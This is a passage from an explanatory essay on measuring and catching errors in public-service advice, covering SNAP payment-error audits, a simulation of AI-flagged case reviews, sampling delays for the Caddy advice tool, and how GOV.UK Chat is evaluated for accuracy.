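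American food-benefit offices already use both kinds of check. Each month every state draws a random sample of households that receive SNAP benefits. Auditors reopen the case files, interview the households again and gather new information. The federal government uses the results to estimate each state's payment error rate, which is the total overpaid and underpaid as a percentage of all benefits. From October 2027, states with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay at least 5% of the cost of benefits.

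The random sample measures errors too late to prevent them, so some states also have experienced staff check selected cases before the money goes out. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated three ways of directing those checks. In the first, a statistical model ranked cases by risk and reviewers searched the riskiest for errors. In the second, an AI system would read each file and flag specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. The third combined the two.

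Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, the combined approach brought 26 below that threshold, risk scores alone brought 25 and AI flags alone brought 19. Where the combined approach and risk scores alone could both get below the threshold, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much of reviewers' time.

Much of that saving comes from the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that checking a flag takes five minutes, that 80% of flags are real, and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors. A reviewer would then correct one error about every eight minutes. Searching one part of an unflagged case would take ten minutes and find an existing error half the time. If one in five of these searches had an error to find, a reviewer would correct one every 100 minutes. Nobody has shown that an AI system can flag SNAP errors this well, and the 80% correction rate is higher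 than most catch rates measured for people reviewing AI advice. The combination still cost less in most of these jurisdictions when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions.

The simulation also depended on the random sample. The risk model learned from audited cases, and the audits recorded why each error had happened. Chohlas-Wood assumed that AI could not detect errors caused by a household not reporting a job, since nothing in the file would reveal them. In Massachusetts, there were too few detectable errors for the AI flags to bring the state to the target. The auditors knew about the unreported jobs because they had interviewed the households. If they had only reread the files, many of these cases would have looked correct, and the official error rate would have been too low.

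A random sample of Caddy's answers would need the same kind of extra evidence, which recordings of the calls would provide. The Money and Pensions Service's *Quality Assurance Customer Facing Assessment Guidance* (2024) describes how independent assessors already judge debt advice afterwards from files, recordings or transcripts. Staff also must not know in advance which answers the reviewers will pick, or they may take more care over those and make the whole service look better than it is.

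### What a delay costs

At 60 wrong answers a week, about 240 will have gone out before the first check if checks happen four weeks after clients receive the answers. A local branch says in Citizens Advice's *About our services* that the national body reviews the quality of advice every quarter. If the charity relied on these existing reviews, a fault that began just after one could produce 780 wrong answers before the next.

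Checking a sample can reveal a fault without identifying most of the clients it affected. Over four weeks, samples of 100 a week would include about 12 of the 240 wrong answers, leaving about 228 clients unidentified. If the errors have a common cause, the service may be able to trace them. For example, if Caddy misread one page of guidance, staff could look up every answer that cited the page and phone those clients, provided the service had kept records linking answers to people. If the errors have nothing in common, staff would have to check all 8,000 answers to find them.

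Checking an answer later can provide better evidence, because the client's claim may have succeeded or failed by then. But outcomes reveal some errors much better than others. If Caddy's answer wrongly leads a client to apply, she will receive a refusal and may come back. If it wrongly leads her to believe she is not entitled, she will probably never apply, so there will be no decision to show that the advice was wrong. This is the selective labels problem again, and it would make a service that found its errors only through outcomes seem more accurate than it was.

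Pooling several weeks of samples has a similar trade-off. Four clean weekly samples of 100 suggest an error rate below 0.75%, a much stronger result than one clean week. But if the guidance changed in the fourth week, 300 of those 400 answers only show how the service performed before the change. A sensible compromise is to check each week's sample promptly, act on any serious error at once, and use the pooled results to estimate the average error rate.

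### GOV.UK Chat, where users do the checking

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's own chatbot, has no approval step. It uses official guidance to answer the public's questions about tax, benefits, visas and other services, and became available in the GOV.UK app in 2026. Between the soft launch in March and the full launch in May, more than 7,800 users submitted over 15,000 questions, according to Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026).

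In the chatbot's official transparency record, the Government Digital Service's *DSIT* (2025), "human review" means review by the user, who can see which pages the answer drew on and is encouraged to check them. The *GOV.UK Chat terms and conditions* (2025) make users responsible for checking accuracy. Software screens each answer before it appears, but staff do not.

Users are poorly placed to check answers because, unlike a Caddy supervisor, someone who asks a chatbot about childcare support usually does not know the rules. The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes early users who thought that answers could not be wrong because they came from GOV.UK, or that they would spot any mistakes. The chatbot now explains the risks when people first open it, and each answer has links. As with Nava's chatbot, though, an exception on another page would be easy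 to miss.

Protection for most users therefore depends on how well the Government Digital Service (GDS) evaluates the system as a whole. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes automated tests against prepared answers, expert review of real conversations, and live monitoring that flags possible problems for a person to examine. Expert review can provide an error rate if GDS picks the conversations at random, but live monitoring can't, because people examine only the flagged cases.

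The Government Digital Service (GDS) reports that GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90%. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, 2026) explains that assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published GOV.UK content, and that many of the failures answered only part of the question. So the 10% of answers that failed are not all false. A partial answer can still do harm if it leaves out a deadline.

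In the first pilot, staff scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand, out of 23,838 questions. In the second, they reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions. Both numbers are large compared with those in the table above. If the 1,338 were a random sample, a score of 90% would have a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points. For a single topic with 50 answers in the sample, the margin would be about eight points, so GDS could know the average score much less precisely for a topic such as visas than for all topics together. GDS has not explained whether it chose the answers at random, or how much of the 90% came from human judgement and how much from automated scoring.

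Most developers of retrieval-based tools in health care have done less. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reviewed 157 studies of such tools and found that 89% tested them only offline, outside any real workflow. Ninety-four of the studies used human raters, but only 26 of those reported how well the raters agreed. An offline test can show that a new version beats the old one on the same questions, but not how often the tool is wrong on the questions people later ask it.

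The Government Digital Service (GDS) has hundreds of thousands of pages of guidance that change daily, so it can't rely on experts alone to check answers. One lesson in its *GOV.UK Chat* is that a larger service will need automated quality assurance to keep its answers good. An automated grader could score every answer within seconds, which would remove the sampling error and most of the delay. But it will also make mistakes, and may share some of them with the chatbot. To find out how often the grader is wrong, GDS would still need experts to grade a random sample of the same answers without seeing the automated scores.
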